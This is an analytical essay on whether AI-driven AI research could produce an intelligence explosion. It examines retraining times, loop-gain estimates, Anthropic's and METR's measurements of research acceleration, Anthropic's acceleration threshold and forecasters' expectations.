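Pretraining is the loop that matters most for a software explosion, because developers usually train a major new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

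Forethought's central guess is that software must double in efficiency about five times before research goes twice as fast. If a cycle starts out as nine months of research followed by three months of training, five doublings cut the research to 4.5 months and the whole cycle to 7.5. Developers can then use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time, which shortens the cycle to six months. Halving the cycle therefore takes six doublings instead of the five that halve research time, or about 20 percent more progress. If developers instead always used better software to train more capable models, training would continue to take three months, and no cycle could be shorter than that.

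Retraining matters more if feedback is very strong. If one doubling would otherwise double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number needed to two. It also matters more if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have a reason to shorten their training runs. To explore this case, Forethought built simple simulations that use half the compute to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI.

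| Doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 30-day initial run | With a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. The simulations can reach infinity only because they set no minimum time for each improvement. By Ord's theorem, any such minimum would remove the infinity, though it might leave most of the earlier acceleration.

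Ord expects training time to have a minimum, since efficiency gains can't continue forever. Forethought's argument also requires developers to spread a training run over enough chips at once. If some steps have to happen in sequence, retraining could slow progress much more. But the simulations leave out more efficient ways of running a model and improvements made after training, which could speed up research without a new training run.

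Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020. Longer runs let developers use more compute without buying more chips, so this trend doesn't mean that shorter runs are impossible. Epoch AI also calculates that runs of more than about nine months waste resources, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training runs for leading models would reach that length around 2027.

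The same reasoning suggests that faster research would make shorter runs worthwhile, because methods would go out of date sooner. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. If ten years of that algorithmic progress happened in one year, the best length for a run would fall from nearly nine months to about one month. Developers would then have a reason to shorten training as research sped up, which Forethought's argument depends on.

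Even a very short training run would not make the whole generation short. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that the run that produces a named model comes after a long series of experiments and unreleased models. Some of this earlier work overlaps with the previous model's training, so the time between releases is only a rough guide to generation time.

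### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a minimum generation time could give an intelligence explosion a recognisable shape. He assumes that each generation improves AI by a constant factor.

| Phase | Generation time | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only research | Long and steady | Exponential |
| AI takes over more of the work | Falling | Super-exponential |
| Fully automated research | Near its minimum | Exponential, but much faster |
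| Room for improvement runs out | Near its minimum | Slows to a plateau |

Suppose that AI doubles in capability each generation, and that the first generation takes a year. Each later generation is 10 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Generations stop shrinking after 24 doublings, which take a little over nine years. After ten years, capability has grown by a factor of about 8.6 billion, and it continues to double every month. If there were no minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into those ten years, and capability would become infinite.

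The third phase might not last long. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it approached physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. If capability in the example meant software efficiency, 24 of those doublings would have happened by the time generations reached their minimum length. The remaining 16 would take 16 months at a steady pace of one a month, and longer if growth slowed near the limits. An explosion could also stop far below physical limits, because training data ran short or because the basic design of today's models couldn't be improved much further.

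In Ord's sequence, growth is geometric at the start, faster than geometric while AI is taking over the work, and geometric again in the third phase. The forecasters' description of a switch from slow to geometric progress fits only the third phase, which begins when the work is fully automated, not when AI first contributes. Even in that phase, geometric growth depends on both assumptions. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress at the minimum generation time would be linear.

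### What measurements along the way can settle

Whether growth has a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves from now on, but researchers can measure only how it has behaved so far. Two growth rules can agree at every level AI has reached and differ at the next one. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the rule, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The returns measured now could later strengthen or weaken.

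Fitting a long record well doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

It can be hard to tell whether progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the initial pace and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement makes software 5 percent better, their formula implies that this observer needs to see about 45 improvements to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress, with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either for the other. By then, software would be about nine times as good. At the pace they use for illustration, with no delay in the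 feedback, collecting this evidence would take nearly ten of the roughly 17 months before progress is expected to become infinite.

Ord still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as some evidence against it. He also wants to know how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten their generation times. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report those times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers.

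## What measurements at AI companies show

AI companies publish almost nothing about how long each generation of models takes to develop. They publish more about how their own models help with research, but the figures measure different things: how much of the work AI does, how well it does that work, and, in surveys, how much more people say they produce with its help. The pace at which the models improve is the most relevant to the four-step argument and the hardest to measure from outside. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful.

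### How much of the work Claude does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. By September the share was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026.

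The same filing shows why counts of code are a poor guide to progress. Engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third. The two figures may count code somewhat differently, but nothing else suggests that Anthropic's research sped up more than fivefold in three months.

The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models classified as leading.

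Even an exact share would not be enough to calculate how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, a fixed sequence of work would finish 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because some of the work that Claude leads still has to wait for training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably made this shift because it finds the models useful. But it did not give the starting share, so the increase could have been from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

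### How well the models do research

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible without changing its results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these factors depend on how inefficient the starting program is, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

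Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

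The test uses only moments when people chose badly, so a model can score above 50 percent without having better judgement than the researchers. Favaro and Clark repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, though with 129 cases chance could shift each score by about eight points.

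*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 recruited experts who were trying to do well. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Measured against the best expert attempt on each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

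Savings like this would ease the shortage of compute for experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, they help sustain acceleration only if they keep growing as AI improves. TasteVal's trend is an early sign that the savings might keep growing, but it covers only about three doublings, on tasks small enough to fit in a benchmark.

Models can also carry out a whole project if people define it well. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents'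 method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Models are weaker at less tidy work. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Harder tests are also becoming difficult to build. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks can measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

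### How much more people think they produce

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The gain in speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the gain in value is how much more useful work the person produces with it. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

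The median reported gain was threefold in speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold in value, depending on the wording of the value question. On one of the value questions, workers put their gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. Value is more relevant than speed to the feedback loop, because producing extra dashboards faster does little to improve the next model.

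METR gives several reasons to distrust even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the research on how people misjudge AI's help, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may favour enthusiasts.

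The best evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their speed comes from a trial in early 2025, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them faster, misjudging its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. In a February update on these trials, METR (2026) reports that developers probably work faster with the newer tools. How much faster is unclear, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

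Anthropic's surveys also had problems. For the models released before Mythos Preview, the company polled fewer than 20 people. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey results gave little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The March poll of 130 research staff, which found a median gain of fourfold, solved the problem of sample size, but the meaning of a fourfold gain is still open to interpretation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain of that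 size very unlikely. Shortly before the release of Mythos Preview, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's messaging system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. The increase from 4 to 12 in seven months is hard to dismiss entirely, because similar biases presumably affected both polls, but the questions and respondents differed.

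### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

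Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as a doubling in how quickly Anthropic develops its AI systems, but METR's conclusion covers only tasks with clear goals and gradable results.

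The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, not by its public release. This let METR include models that Anthropic had never released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

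The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from every developer included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested two things that might explain the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

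METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra pace, perhaps 80 percent. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

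METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which bear directly on the strength of feedback. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

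### What a doubled pace implies

If AI's help has doubled the pace of progress and the pace then stays there, the multiplier 1/(1 − k) equals 2, so the loop gain k is one half. This is strong feedback but well below the threshold of one. In each generation, half of the improvement comes from people and other outside inputs, and half from the previous generation's improvement.

METR's uncertainty makes little difference to this conclusion, as long as the pace has settled.

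| Pace compared with before | Loop gain if AI caused the whole increase | Loop gain if AI caused 80 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.53 |

But the pace may not have settled. In the earlier example, a loop gain of 1.2 also made the second gain about twice the first, so a single doubling could be the end of a limited speed-up or the start of an unlimited one. In the following rounds, the pace would stay near 2 with a loop gain of one half, but would rise to 3.6 and then 5.4 with a loop gain of 1.2. METR's estimate is too imprecise to show a small change of pace from one model to the next, but it could show a rise to 5.4.

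A doubled pace of progress also implies that individual researchers work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each has contributed one unit of progress per year. If compute still adds one, algorithms must add three to double the total from two to four. If algorithms originally contributed somewhat more than half, they must improve 2.5 times as fast instead of three times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

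Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so this factor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the uplift needed by October is tenfold.

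That is close to the staff's own figure of 12, which she finds surprising. The agreement modestly supports both numbers, but the poll was very informal and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If compute for experiments mattered less than labour, a much smaller uplift would be enough.

### Fifteen percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop gain from its parts, without using the pace of progress at Anthropic. Rearranging their elasticity condition gives three factors to multiply:

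return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, the return to research, which is the ratio of their growth rates, is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The last factor is the elasticity of 6.5 between algorithmic efficiency and capability. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 0.065 points for each 1 percent of extra training compute. The same figure applies to algorithms only if a 1 percent gain in their efficiency raises the index as much as 1 percent more compute does.

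The middle factor is the one that nobody has measured directly. The condition shows how large it would have to be:

1 × effect of capability on research effort × 6.5 > 1

For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each additional index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so moving from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

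To see whether recent models have come close, Cunningham and colleagues take the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. The index rose by 16 points. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, using the poll about Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. In logarithms, the effect is ln 4/16, or 0.087, and the loop gain is:

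1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

A constant loop gain of 0.56 would eventually multiply the pace of progress by about 2.3, which is close to METR's estimate. One calculation uses a staff survey and the other uses test scores, but both have such wide margins of error that the close match is partly luck.

### How far the answer moves

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the calculation | Loop gain |
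|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 0.38 |
| Efficiency raises capability half as much as compute does | 0.28 |
| The true uplift is 2-fold | 0.28 |
| The 4-fold uplift applies to labour only, by Greenblatt's rule | 0.31 |

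Only one row exceeds the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole model-building process, including the stages after pretraining, improves tenfold a year. If that is right, a fourfold uplift over 16 points would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

However, the tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each unit of logarithmic growth, a tenfold gain in efficiency and a fivefold gain in training compute would together raise the index by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI measured a rise of 14. If compute grew fivefold, a 14-point rise implies that efficiency grew only about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, and the index may miss some gains, but this check suggests that the return to research is below 1.

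The threefold figure for growth in research effort may be too low for recent months, since the 100-fold rise at OpenAI suggests that the use of AI models in research has grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this use because it was probably a small part of spending in the years their other figures cover.

If many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the elasticity of 6.5 is too high for a company whose compute is fixed.

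The uplift figure probably leads to an overestimate of the loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated. By Greenblatt's rule, even a true fourfold uplift would speed up research by a factor of only about 2.1 if compute stayed fixed.

Another problem is that the calculation averages over more than a year, which could make the result too low, because what matters is the effect of the latest index point. Suppose the first eight points had raised uplift from 1 to 1.4, and the next eight from 1.4 to 4. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but the last eight points would have raised uplift by 14 percent each, giving a loop gain of about 0.85. Reported uplift was small in early 2025 and large a year later, which suggests that the effect of each point has been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues also think it has.

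Their paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and its uplift figure dates from March. The twelvefold uplift in the October poll would give a higher result. If the model in that poll had scored the same as Opus 4.8, 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop gain would be 1.01, just above the threshold. The model was newer, though, and probably scored higher. If it was 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the loop gain would be 0.67. Either figure would also have to be reduced substantially to account for exaggeration and for the part of research that depends on compute.

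Based on the available numbers, the loop gain in 2026 is therefore probably below one, though there is a real chance that the gain for the latest models is closer to one than the average suggests. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot use it to improve the estimate.

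### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of AI research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

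In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same risk report was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

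At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded on 6 November that the company had probably already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

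This threshold measures how fast progress is. Whether progress keeps getting faster without more outside inputs depends on whether the loop gain reaches one. A company whose loop gain settles at 0.5 eventually reaches twice its old pace, which meets the policy's first condition, and stays at that pace. At 0.4, it never exceeds 1.67 times its old pace. At 1.2, it passes twice its old pace and continues to much higher multiples. The announcement is therefore evidence that AI contributes a great deal to its successors, but it doesn't show which of these paths Anthropic is on.

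The policy also uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. That period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case its recent pace would be less than twice the policy's baseline. A threshold based on pace still makes sense for safety, because a company moving twice as fast as before has half as much time to test each advance, whether or not it keeps speeding up.

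### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a small study in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

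The forecasters also said that if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecast would be 20.5 percent among experts and 18 percent among superforecasters. Success on day-long research tasks would hardly change their forecasts, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up and that a large acceleration in the supply of chips was unlikely.

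A doubling at one company by late 2026 makes these probabilities look low. The evidence is not conclusive, because the forecasts were about a tripling and METR's estimate with models from all developers was only 1.4. Mowshowitz reports that even Greenblatt, a specialist, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

In May 2026, Clark forecast a 60 percent chance that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about whether AI can do this work on its own, rather than how fast progress would be. It and the earlier forecasts could all be right, because a system might build its successor without human help and still not triple the growth of effective compute.

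After METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the figures cover only February to August 2026, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding requires each speed-up to cause another that is at least as large, and the public data do not show this.

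### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would do most to narrow the range. Companies could report how fast their algorithmic efficiency improves, ideally separately for small and large training runs. They could also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and how each part grows. With both, outsiders could calculate the return to research instead of assuming that it is 1. Companies could publish these figures without revealing their technical methods, so there is less reason to keep the figures secret, although they might still help a rival to plan.

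Companies could count how many of their technical advances came mainly from AI, and publish how well autonomous agents do on real training problems on a given budget. Testing people, agents and mixed teams on the same problems would show where extra spending on AI stops improving results. Interviewing staff about what the models do badly would help identify the next bottleneck.

Better surveys would not cost much. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more accurately than the staff themselves. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, and to remove some participants' AI access for a month so that their answers about what they would give up to keep it have real consequences.

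The most useful missing number is how much one more index point increases research output. When a new model is ready, a company could measure this by giving it to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the old one for a few weeks. If the new model scored three points higher, and the other inputs in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation are right, about 59 percent more research from the teams with the new model would imply a loop gain of one, and 30 percent more would imply a loop gain of about 0.57. Managers would have to judge the research without knowing which model each team had used, and some of the best results might not be recognisable until the company had used them to train another model.
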